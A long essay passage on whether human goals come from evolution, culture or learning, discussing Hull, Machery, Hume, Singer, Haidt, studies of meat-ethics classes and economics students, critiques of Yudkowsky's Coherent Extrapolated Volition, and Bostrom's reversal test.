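Culture can also make a genetic change less necessary. Mongolian herders live largely on dairy products, but few of them have the gene variants that let adults digest lactose. They ferment much of their milk, and microbes break down part of the lactose in the process. *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation* (Waring, Wood and Xue, 2021) suggests that cultural adaptation is replacing genetic adaptation in the long term. Lactase tablets fit that idea, since people who can buy them no longer need the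 variants to digest lactose.

Some researchers think the ability to learn social rules evolved in a similar way. Once groups punished people who broke their rules, a child who learned the rules quickly would have grown up with more friends and fewer enemies. Any genes that helped children do this would have spread, and groups of good learners could then have maintained more complicated rules.

Children learn rules eagerly. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing". When a puppet played it differently, many of the children objected, although nobody had told them to enforce the rules. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, including some pointless steps. When a transparent box made it plain that these steps were useless, the chimpanzees tended to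 skip them, but the children kept copying them.

Three-year-olds have already had a lot of practice at being told what to do, so these experiments don't prove that the habit is inborn. Later researchers found similar copying among Bushman children in southern Africa, but far less among Aka forager children in central Africa. And nobody has found the genes involved or dated their spread, as researchers have for milk digestion.

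If the account is right, though, people are good at learning culture because their ancestors lived in cultures, which makes XiXiDu's contrast between culture and human nature hard to draw.

### Is there such a thing as human nature?

The philosopher David Hull argued in 1986 that biology doesn't support the traditional idea of human nature. According to that idea, a kind of thing has a nature if all its members share some trait that makes them what they are. Every atom of gold, for example, has 79 protons, and an atom with 78 is platinum. Members of a species don't have to share such a trait. A girl who can never learn a language is still human, because her parents are.

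Hull thought of a species as something like a family tree. Its members vary, and natural selection can't work unless they do. If some trait did belong to all humans and to nothing else, that would be a temporary accident that a mutation could end. The most common version of a trait isn't the only normal one either, since blood group AB is rare but isn't a defect.

Edouard Machery accepted much of this in his 2008 paper *A Plea for Human Nature*, but thought Hull had defeated only an old-fashioned version of the idea. Machery defines human nature as the set of traits that people tend to have because of the evolution of their species. The traits don't have to be unique to humans, and a person can lack some of them and still be human.

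| Trait | Do most people have it? | Is it a result of the species' evolution? | Is it part of human nature for Machery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Readiness to learn social rules | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Digesting milk as an adult | No | Yes | No |
| Knowing that fire is hot | Yes | No, people learn it | No |
| Refusing pork | No | No, people learn it | No |

Like Tooby and Cosmides's definition, this one is narrower than "everything people do with an evolved brain", but it has some odd results. Digesting milk as an adult would become part of human nature if the gene variants that allow it spread from a third of adults to most of them, even though nothing would have changed for anyone who already had one. The definition may also exclude motives that evolved in only one sex.

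Tim Lewens, another philosopher, objected that Machery has no good reason to leave out what people learn from each other. If cultural change is one way a species evolves, a learned skill that nearly everyone has, such as making fire, should count too. Machery can reply that a useful idea of human nature has to exclude something. That is a fair reason to exclude some traits, but the choice of which ones then depends on what researchers find useful, which Hull would probably accept.

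Hull and Machery disagree mainly about whether a list of common evolved traits should be called "human nature", and less about the facts. Hull worried that people would keep reading more into the term, for example by treating anyone without the usual traits as defective.

Even on Machery's account, some wants can't be classed as either evolved or cultural. A man who refuses pork probably learned the rule with the help of an evolved readiness to learn rules. Researchers can explain why he refuses pork and his neighbour doesn't, since they grew up in different families, but they can't say what percentage of his own refusal is cultural.

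## Does learning change what people ultimately want?

XiXiDu attributed what people want to their intellectual development as well as their culture. Intellectual development here means changes in what people want that come from learning, argument and reflection. In *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, XiXiDu claimed that people take up careful reasoning as a tool for reaching their goals, but that using it alters or deletes those goals.

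One of XiXiDu's examples is a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt better and feed his tribe. Reasoning should help him do both. But once he has learned about ethical theories such as utilitarianism, he may end up wanting to eliminate poverty in Obscureistan. He began reasoning to work out how to achieve his goals, and it led him to new conclusions about which goals he ought to have. XiXiDu asked how much of the new want comes from pursuing the old goals rationally and how much is a side effect of reasoning itself.

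A man who has fed his tribe may learn about poverty abroad and want to end it. Whether this is a new ultimate goal depends on why he fed his tribe. If he can't bear to see anyone go hungry, he may only have discovered that more people are hungry than he thought. If he cared about his tribe because it was his, ending poverty abroad is a new goal.

### Why someone might stop cooperating

XiXiDu's other example is a person who cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma until they study game theory. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs might look like this:

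| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get $2, partner gets $2 | You get $0, partner gets $3 |
| **You defect** | You get $3, partner gets $0 | You get $1, partner gets $1 |

You earn a dollar more by defecting, whatever your partner does. But suppose you value each dollar your partner gets at w times a dollar of your own. If your partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2w to you and defecting is worth 3, so cooperating is better for you if w is above 0.5. If your partner defects, cooperating is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the threshold is again 0.5.

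Several kinds of people might therefore start defecting after a course in game theory:

- Someone whose w was always 0.2 may have cooperated because they hadn't worked out the payoffs. The course helped them get what they already wanted.
- Someone who likes to cooperate with cooperators may now expect other people to defect. Their beliefs have changed, but their goal hasn't.
- Someone whose w is still 0.7 may have got the idea that rational people always defect. They are confused.
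- Someone's w may have fallen from 0.7 to 0.2. Only this person has lost a goal.

The reader who attributed every such change to better means or confusion also pointed out that cooperating is rational for someone who doesn't want to cheat their partner, or who expects the partner to spend the money much as they would. That is right, but it doesn't show that w can't fall. A student who spends a year among people who treat concern for a partner as naive might come to care less about partners.

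### Can an argument change a terminal goal?

The philosopher David Hume would have said that if w fell, something other than reasoning must have lowered it. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A man can work out by reasoning that his glass contains vinegar, and he will then stop wanting to drink it. But a man who cares little about his partner has made no factual mistake for reasoning to correct.

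*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares Hume's view with Nick Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Even if this is true of all possible minds, learning may still change people's goals.

Peter Singer gave reasoning a larger role in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. He thought evolution had made people care about their relatives and those who return favours. But people also have to defend their conduct to the rest of their group, and "it's good for me" doesn't persuade anyone else, so they look for reasons that would hold for anybody in their position. Someone who argues like this for long enough may notice that their group is only one among many and that the same reasons apply to outsiders. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because people who step on it can end up further along than they meant to go. Such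 reasoning is one way the hunter could come to care about Obscureistan.

A follower of Hume can reply that the argument persuades only people who already want to be consistent. A hunter who says that his tribe matters more to him because it is his has made no factual mistake. Singer could answer that few people are content to give such an answer when others ask for their reasons. That psychological claim may well be true.

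The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks arguments change people's moral judgements much less than Singer supposes. In a 2001 paper he proposed that people judge right and wrong by quick intuition and mostly reason afterwards, to defend the judgement. He and his colleagues had told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many students called this wrong because of risks that the story ruled out, and kept to their verdict when they ran out of reasons. The choice blindness experiments, in which people fluently defended opinions they hadn't expressed, also fit Haidt's account.

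Later researchers pointed out that many people don't believe the brother and sister would come to no harm, so these people may still have thought their reasons were good. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defence of the couple. The strong argument made people more accepting if they had to think for two minutes before answering. Haidt had also accepted that people can change each other's minds by talking, so his view allows for learning, though more through other people than through private thought.

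Singer and Haidt both describe changes that can happen without people seeking them. In her 2018 book *Aspiration*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who try to acquire a value they don't yet hold. A woman who finds symphonies dull may take a course in classical music because she suspects she is missing something. She can't yet say what is good about the music, so it is hard to see what reason she has to take the course. Callard argues that she acts on a *proleptic* reason, one based on a value she only partly grasps. If she merely wanted to impress her boss, she could stop once she knew enough to bluff, but an aspiring music lover would consider it a failure to learn only that much.

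Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values can change, uses Callard's account alongside L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experiences*. These are events such as becoming a parent, which change people's values in ways they can't foresee. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change:

- *Replacement*, when a new value takes the place of an old one. For example, a meat eater comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian.
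- *Development*, when a person adds a value and keeps the old ones. For example, someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well.
- *Refinement*, when a person's idea of a value becomes more detailed. For example, someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things decides that it also rules out misleading people with true ones.

Under this scheme, learning deletes the hunter's goal only if he stops caring about feeding his tribe. If he still cares about his tribe and now also cares about Obscureistan, he has developed a value, which is much less worrying than XiXiDu's talk of deletion suggests.

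One can always say that the music student wanted pleasure all along and has found a new way to get it. Ammann replies that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they had never thought about, so they can't have had a view on everything in advance. Nor can all their later values have been present from the start, since the same person could come to hold different ones. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. Ammann counts a change as genuine only if the person could have developed different values, as this child could.

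This is a strong objection to the idea that adults' values already exist in the child, but a weaker one to Hume's view, because the pacifist and the believer in a strong state may both still hate violence and disagree only about what prevents it.

### Meat purchases after an ethics class

Experiments on teaching can at least show whether arguments change what people do, but until recently there were few good ones. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities that bore directly on the question. They suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but they were too few to support much of a conclusion.

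*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reported a much larger test at a Californian university. Singer and Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. This was partly because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating it about as often.

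The experiment involved 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. For one week, some discussion groups read an article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other groups read an article by Singer, who argues that people should give money to the distant poor instead of spending it on luxuries. All the students discussed their article for 50 minutes and could watch a related video at home.

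The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which left out most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the others.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the test in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), and they describe a similar one that Andrew Jalil and colleagues ran in economics classes at another college.

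| Study | What students learned about | Meat purchases before | Meat purchases after | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2020 | Ethics of factory farming | 52% | 45% | 52% throughout |
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues, 2023 | Ethics of factory farming | 51% | 42% | No change |
| Jalil and colleagues, 2020 | Climate and health | 58% | 54%, then back to about 58% within the year | 65–67% throughout |

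The repeat experiment had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the classes, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The first experiment also gave students a $10 voucher for a restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only 10% of the students in each group who used the voucher bought a vegetarian or vegan meal, but this part of the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the lesson.

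Even where students bought less meat, they rarely gave it up. In the first experiment, only two students were clearly vegetarian afterwards, and one of them had bought no meat before the class. The reduction lasted at least several weeks. The researchers hoped to follow students for a year or more in the second experiment, but the pandemic stopped them, so only the economics classes provide evidence covering a whole year.

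According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, the researchers took the first experiment as evidence that ethics classes can influence what students do. But it isn't clear that rational thinking was responsible. Afterward, 43% of students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29% of the others. Yet students' opinions barely predicted what they bought. The correlation was −.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in meat purchases. Schwitzgebel and colleagues acknowledge that students may have responded to the argument, to their feelings about suffering animals or to the people around them.

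The second experiment ruled out some of these possibilities. Every instructor who taught the meat lesson in the first experiment was a vegetarian, so this time Schwitzgebel and colleagues included instructors who ate meat. They also showed only half the groups a film with factory-farm footage. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no detectable difference between groups that saw the film and groups that didn't. Opinions shifted even among students whose instructors said they ate meat. The film may have had more effect on purchases, but there were too few receipts to be sure.

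Students also seem to have influenced each other. Before leaving the room, they could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One instructor remembered a student standing up to announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

The students who read Singer's article are closer to XiXiDu's hunter, since they read an argument for helping poor people far away. Afterwards they were less inclined than the students who had read about meat to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, averaging −0.33 against 0.04 on a scale from −3 to +3. They may have resented the argument, or it may have made them realise that restaurant meals count as luxuries. Either way, an hour of Singer's reasoning did little to move them towards his view.

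The meat experiments show that a short lesson can change behaviour, but not that it can change terminal goals. Most students probably disliked animal suffering already. They may have learned how much suffering meat production causes, or just remembered it when they ordered. Both explanations are consistent with Hume's view that reason serves existing desires.

### Are economics students less cooperative?

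Economics courses teach many students the game theory in XiXiDu's second example, and economics students tend to behave more selfishly in experiments. In 1981 Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported that economics graduate students put about 20% of their money into a fund that benefited the whole group, while other participants put in about 49%. In a 1993 study by Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students played a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs in the earlier table. Economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%.

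Economics students' higher defection rate could come from *learning*, if the courses make students less cooperative, or *selection*, if less cooperative people choose economics. If economics students defect 60% of the time in both their first and final years, selection is the likely explanation. If they start at 39%, like everyone else, and reach 60% by their final year, the courses may be responsible.

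Frank and his colleagues found some evidence that studying economics affects cooperation and honesty. Students in other subjects cooperated more in their later years at university, but economics students showed little increase. The researchers also asked students at the start and end of term whether they would, for example, return a lost envelope containing $100. A larger share of students gave less honest answers at the end of term in a microeconomics class taught by a specialist in game theory than in one taught by a specialist in economic development. But these answers were about imaginary cases. When Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left envelopes containing $10 in classrooms, people returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in others.

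Most of the other evidence favours selection:

- In 1991 John Carter and Michael Irons reported that economics students already played the ultimatum game more selfishly in their first year.
- Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied donations at the University of Zurich, where students could add a few francs for two charitable funds when they paid their fees. They concluded in 2003 that studying economics didn't reduce giving, and that the less generous students had been so from the start.
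- In 2024 Daniele Girardi and colleagues published a comparison of students before and after four different microeconomics courses. They found no discernible effect on selfishness or on how selfish students expected other people to be.

The best evidence that learning changes what people ultimately want comes from Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose, who followed donations by students at the University of Washington. About 5% of economics majors gave to a campus activist group in a given term, compared with 8% of other students. The economics majors gave less from the start, and further courses made no difference. But students with other majors gave less after taking an economics course. The activist group leaned to the left, so the course may have changed their politics or their opinion of the group rather than how much they cared about other people.

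Even the gap between economics students and others in the prisoner's dilemma may not reflect different goals. It nearly disappeared in Frank's experiment when players could promise each other to cooperate. If economics students simply cared less about their partners, an unenforceable promise shouldn't have made much difference. They may instead have expected strangers to defect, or thought the point of the game was to win money. People like XiXiDu's cooperator may exist, but the typical economics student isn't one of them.

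### Asking a better-informed self

If learning can change people's goals, someone who wants to help another person has to choose between what that person wants now and what they would want after learning more. Many philosophers prefer the second. In 1986 Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew all about his body would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. Railton used this kind of idealised preference to explain what is good for a person.

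Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is box A but his *volition* is box B.

Most people would accept this about the boxes, where only one fact is missing. Yudkowsky proposed going much further, by having a powerful AI estimate what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had matured together. The AI would then act where the results strongly agreed.

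A strong desire can be overruled by what a person would want if they were more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it.

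Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction of this kind:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other volitions.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, for example if Fred could grow into several different people.
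- *Muddle* is how far the person contradicts themselves, like someone who will want a banana only if they don't get one.

A strong, clear wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which people's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

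### Does the procedure create the values it claims to find?

XiXiDu thought the procedure would invent values. To find out what Fred would want if he knew more, the AI has to predict the effects of educating him, and education changes what people want. On this view, the AI doesn't uncover Fred's real wishes, just as a university that teaches a hunter mathematics doesn't uncover a mathematician who was already there. XiXiDu also expected a feedback loop, in which the AI changes the world to suit the predicted people and the real people then adapt to that world.

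XiXiDu noted that people don't watch a film if they already know it. A Fred who knew everything would not want to see any film, but it would be absurd to keep films from the real Fred for that reason.

A reader replied that the informed self only advises the present one. On this view, the AI should ask what an informed Fred would want for Fred as he is now, just as someone who doesn't want to see a film again can still recommend it to a friend. Railton had set up his account the same way. The philosopher Michael Smith later illustrated the difference between what a calm self would do and what it would advise, using a squash player who has just lost and is furious. If she were calm and rational, she would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But in her present state she would probably hit him with her racket if she got that close, so her calm self would advise her to leave the court.

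This reply deals with the film, but not with the hunter. If the hunter's educated self advises him based on the hunter's present concerns, he can tell the hunter where to find game and which berries are poisonous, but not to start caring about Obscureistan. If the educated self goes by his own concerns, he may tell the hunter to give up hunting and devote his life to ending poverty. The first kind of advice leaves no room for moral growth, which Yudkowsky wanted to include. The second brings back XiXiDu's objection, because the advice depends on how education changed the adviser.

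The adviser's judgment may also depend on the order in which they learned things. In the 1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether one person could fully appreciate every life they might lead. A man who spends ten years in a monastery and then raises a family may compare the two lives differently from a man who lives them in the opposite order, and neither order is obviously correct.

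Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that different versions of Fred, after years of study, would probably design different AIs, and that today's Fred might not recognise any of them. His measure of spread is meant to detect such cases, and where spread is high, the AI should leave people's options open. If many different educations led Fred to the same wish, it would be hard to claim that one of them had created it. XiXiDu could still say that all these educations make Fred more knowledgeable and faster at thinking, and that this may be what changed him.

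Someone also has to decide which changes to include in the prediction. Yudkowsky joked that a program could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret its waving leaves as his volition. To prevent this, he said the AI should extrapolate people in the way they wish it to. But Fred has never thought about how he wants to be extrapolated. If the AI uses his present opinion, it relies on the ignorance it was supposed to correct, and if it uses his informed opinion, it first has to choose how to inform him.

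XiXiDu also worried that if an AI could answer any question, people might lose interest in research, and a Nobel prize would mean little. Readers answered that people would still enjoy games, art and competition, and that the AI could leave some problems for people to solve. XiXiDu replied that the mere existence of such an AI would spoil discovery. But if most people agreed with XiXiDu, an AI that followed their wishes would have a reason to limit itself or never provide the answers.

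Another reader pointed out that the proposal exists because people's values change. If people's goals changed as little as a roundworm's, it would be enough to find out what they want now, without predicting what they would want after reflection.

### Telling learning from distortion

Unless every change of goals is a loss, people need a way to distinguish the music student from a cult recruit. Both end up with values their earlier selves wouldn't have understood. Philosophers and participants in the debate about Yudkowsky's proposal have suggested several things to check.

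| What to check | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Is the person glad about the change afterwards? | The cult recruit is glad too |
| Would the person have agreed beforehand if someone had explained it? | The music student can't yet understand the explanation |
| Does the new want survive when the person gives up false beliefs? | A teacher can change someone's mind with facts that are true but one-sided |
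| Would the person end up with the same want after learning things in another order? | Someone could reasonably become a nurse or a carpenter |
| Could the person question the change, resist it or stop it? | Small children have little control over their upbringing |

Being glad of a change afterwards is the weakest of these, because a process that changes people's values can also change the standard by which they judge it. One of XiXiDu's readers imagined redesigning dogs so that they no longer care about dominance and live in peace forever, and thought the dogs probably wouldn't complain. Another reader warned against confusing what someone wouldn't complain about afterwards with what they would willingly choose.

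Requiring people's agreement before a change protects them better than seeking it afterward. Yudkowsky thought that a friend shouldn't act on a prediction of someone's wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting each other and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. But if people could change only in ways they already understood, they would lose most of what they gain from long study or from becoming parents. The rule makes more sense as a limit on what others may do to a person than as a limit on what people may do themselves.

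Checking for false beliefs works well for Lonnie, who will stop wanting milk as soon as he learns what is wrong with him. It would also expose a cult that attracts members with invented miracles. It helps less with the meat experiments, because the assigned reading gave only one side. Rachels's facts may all be correct, but a student might have reached a different view after reading an equally good article on the other side. The instructors did present both sides in discussion, so the change in opinion looks more like learning than it would if the students had only read Rachels or watched the film.

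Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on *self-determination*, or how far people can direct the process themselves. The music student chose her course, can argue with the teacher and can drop out. A cult that cuts a recruit off from friends and punishes doubt takes these options away, so the recruit's new values are suspect even if some of the cult's teachings are true.

This test seems the most useful, because it doesn't require anyone to know which values are correct or to predict where a person will end up. It also allows for degrees. For example, the students in the ethics classes could disagree openly and answer the questionnaire anonymously, but their courses required the reading, and when many people in a room take a pledge, the others feel some pressure to join them. However, a person's ability to direct their own learning also comes from earlier learning. A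 girl whose parents taught her never to question the elders may choose to stay in her community without being forced, but it is hard to say how free that choice is.

By this test, XiXiDu's hunter has learned something if he read about poverty, argued with people who disagreed, and could have gone back to hunting without losing his friends. The fact that his new goal differs from his old one doesn't count against it. Someone could still insist on judging the new goal by his evolved intuitions, but they would have to explain why those intuitions should be the final standard.

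## Should people keep what evolution formed?

The reader who began the 2011 argument claimed that people want to overcome only some of what evolution built into them. This is easily confused with the claim that overcoming evolved traits would be unwise, or that it would be wrong, but an argument for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a man may want to keep a temper that has already lost him two jobs, and a woman may long to lose her fear of heights even though keeping some of it may be wise.

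| Claim | What would support it | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| *Descriptive*: people mostly don't want to overcome their evolved traits | What people choose when they can change a trait | Proof that the trait is useful |
| *Prudential*: overcoming them would be unwise | Evidence that people who change a trait end up worse off by their own standards | The fact that people are fond of the trait |
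| *Moral*: overcoming them would be wrong | A reason why the trait, or leaving it alone, matters morally | The fact that the trait evolved |

There is little evidence on the descriptive claim, because until recently people could do little about their motives except resist them. In a 2008 study by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, young adults were much less willing to take a drug to boost traits they saw as central to who they were, such as kindness, than to boost traits such as memory. Appetite seems to be different. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about one adult in eight had taken a drug like Ozempic, which reduces hunger, though many took it for diabetes. People may want to keep the motives they identify with and lose some of the others.

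### Judging a new goal by the old ones

The participant who brought up Obscureistan in 2011 also explained that people rarely want to drop a terminal goal because they still have it while they decide. Suppose a company offers a mother a pill that would replace her love for her children with an equally satisfying love of stamps. She will refuse because she foresees that she would neglect her children. As with Obscureistan, the promise that she would be just as happy doesn't address her objection.

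In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik quotes a similar example from computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, in which an arsonist alters a book lover to enjoy burning books. *Goal preservation* means preventing one's goals from changing, except in ways that are desirable according to those goals. People attempt this with marriage vows and corporate mission statements, but they often fail, partly because they can't copy themselves or restore their brains to an earlier state.

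This argument supports the descriptive claim, and also the prudential one if we judge what is wise by a person's present goals. But it applies equally to every terminal goal, whatever its origin. If XiXiDu's hunter has come to care about ending poverty in Obscureistan for its own sake, he has the same reason to keep that goal as to keep loving his children. A cult member has the same reason to stay devoted to the cult. Tomasik points out that medieval peasants might have been horrified by today's irreligion and equality between the sexes. Few people now regret that the peasants couldn't make their values permanent.

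Present goals can also conflict. A father may want both time with his children and status at work, and find that he usually puts status first. Weakening his desire for status would set back one of these goals and advance the other. People also have goals about their goals, like the music student who wants to learn to love symphonies. The argument is therefore strong against the stamp pill, which serves none of the mother's present goals, but much weaker against a change that serves some of a person's present goals.

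### When to trust evolved design

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, compare evolution to a great engineer whose work people barely understand. Before trying to improve on that work, they suggest asking why, if the change would be an improvement, people haven't already evolved to be that way. If there is no good answer, the change probably has a hidden cost. They describe three kinds of good answer:

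- *Changed trade-offs.* People no longer live as their ancestors did. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so a hungrier brain was a bigger risk when food was scarce. Noticing every movement nearby helped people avoid predators, but makes it harder to study.
- *Value discordance.* People want things that don't help them leave descendants. Evolution never gave people an easy way to switch off their fertility, but many people want one. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but can turn one into a device for collecting rainwater.
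- *Evolutionary restrictions.* People have tools that natural selection lacks. A trait that is useful only when complete, and harmful at every stage before that, is unlikely to evolve, but an engineer could plan the whole route in advance.

The rule often gives a qualified answer. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful. But it also does other things that scientists don't fully understand, so a drug that let people sleep less might still harm them. Bostrom and Sandberg find no general reason to trust the evolved level of appetite, but they add that losing weight has its own risks and that an aversion to unhealthy food might be safer than a weaker appetite overall.

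The rule is harder to apply to anger. If anger evolved to stop others from treating a person badly, courts and police have changed the trade-off, and people can probably manage with a milder temper than their ancestors could. But few people go to court over minor wrongs, such as a flatmate ruining their coat, and others might still take advantage of someone who never got angry. The rule therefore favours reducing anger rather than eliminating it.

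All of this concerns the prudential claim. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), which restates the rule, suggests that moral unease about altering human nature may also be partly prudential. People may sense that meddling with something complicated is dangerous and experience this as a feeling that it is wrong. If that were the whole explanation, the unease should fade once a change had proved safe.

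### Kass and Fukuyama on human nature

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, thinks some of the unease should remain. In a 1997 essay against human cloning, he argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. His examples include father-daughter incest, even with consent, and eating human flesh. On this view, Haidt's students were showing good sense when they kept condemning the brother and sister after running out of reasons.

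Kass admitted that revulsion isn't an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that used to disgust them. Marriage between black and white Americans is an example. Repugnance may be a reason to stop and look for what is wrong, but people need some other way to tell whether something is wrong or they are only prejudiced against it.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued for preserving human nature in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*. He reasoned that people differ in talent, looks and wealth, so if they have equal rights, it must be because of something they share. He called this Factor X and identified it with the combination of human reason, moral choice and emotion. If engineers gave some people a different combination, the basis for equality might disappear. He also thought good and bad traits are linked, so people who never felt jealousy would never feel love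 either.

The claim that jealousy is linked to love is factual, and researchers could test it and others like it one at a time. The argument about rights doesn't explain why newborn babies, who lack much of the package, have rights. Fukuyama could reply that they belong to a species whose members normally have it. But by that reasoning, a man who took a drug to become less jealous would keep his rights, because he would still belong to that species. Fukuyama's worry that the rich might buy better traits for their children is more serious, but it supports controlling who gets the technology rather than keeping every trait as it is.

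### Is nature a moral guide?

In his essay *Nature* (1874), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the advice to follow nature is either empty or absurd. If nature means everything that happens, including what people do, nobody can disobey the advice. If it means what happens without human interference, people disobey the advice whenever they build a bridge or put up a lightning rod. Mill added that nature kills everyone, often after torments for which a person who inflicted them would be sentenced to death. He thought people become brave and clean through training that overcomes their instincts.

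Thomas Huxley, the biologist best known for defending Darwin, reached a similar conclusion in an 1893 lecture. He observed that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. Learning how people came to have good and bad tendencies therefore gives no new reason to prefer the good ones. Huxley thought that moral progress depended on fighting natural selection, and he later compared society to a garden that weeds would overrun if the gardener stopped work. The comparison slightly understates evolution's role if sympathy also evolved, because people would then be using some evolved tendencies to hold back others. The first reader in the 2011 thread had roughly this in mind.

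Hume had already complained that writers on morality move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The argument "jealousy evolved, so people ought to keep it" needs a further premise, such as "people ought to keep what evolved", and Mill and Huxley give good reasons to reject that premise.

The opposite argument, "Jealousy evolved only because it spread genes, so people may as well get rid of it," is also missing a premise. And if XiXiDu could show that a desire came entirely from culture, that alone wouldn't be a reason to keep it or get rid of it.

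### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many people defend human traits only because those traits are what people have now. They apply their test to intelligence. Some critics think that safely raising everyone's intelligence would do more harm than good, for example because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether lowering intelligence would be good instead. Nearly all would say no. They must then believe that human intelligence happens to be at a level where a small change in either direction would make things worse.

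Most points on a curve aren't peaks, so the critics need to explain why this one is. If they can't, they may have *status quo bias*, an unjustified preference for whatever already exists. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose from six combinations of price and reliability.

| Customers | Chose the service they already had | Chose the other group's service |
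|---|---|---|
| With reliable service | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| With unreliable service | 58.3% | 5.8% |

The human heart is probably about the right size for the body, because people with hearts that were too large or too small would have left fewer descendants and the heart's job hasn't changed. To use this argument for another trait, a critic would have to show that it has the same job and drawbacks as it did for early humans, that selection had time to find the best level, and that what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. Bostrom and Ord think the argument fails for intelligence on several of these points.

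A critic could also say that the change itself would be too disruptive. Bostrom and Ord answer by imagining that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, so everyone has a permanent gene therapy that raises intelligence just enough to cancel the effect. Years later, the poison begins to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become cleverer than anyone was before. Hardly anyone would recommend adding more poison to prevent this, although the result is the same as enhancing people who were never poisoned.

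The test also applies to motives, such as parental love. Most people would think it bad to make parents love their children less, and many would also dislike making parents so devoted that they cheated other families. There may well be a best level in between, since parents have limited time and sympathy. But evolution may not have found it, because the level of devotion that gave foragers the most descendants could easily be too high or too low for people who share a city with millions of strangers.

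The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to think that preferring the status quo isn't always a bias. People can value a particular thing that exists, such as an old painting, and refuse to swap it for a slightly better one. Someone could feel the same about human love. Cohen's argument implies that people should accept a replacement only if it is more than slightly better. The argument applies only to things that are already valuable, so it doesn't support keeping a taste for cruelty.

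### Moral enhancement

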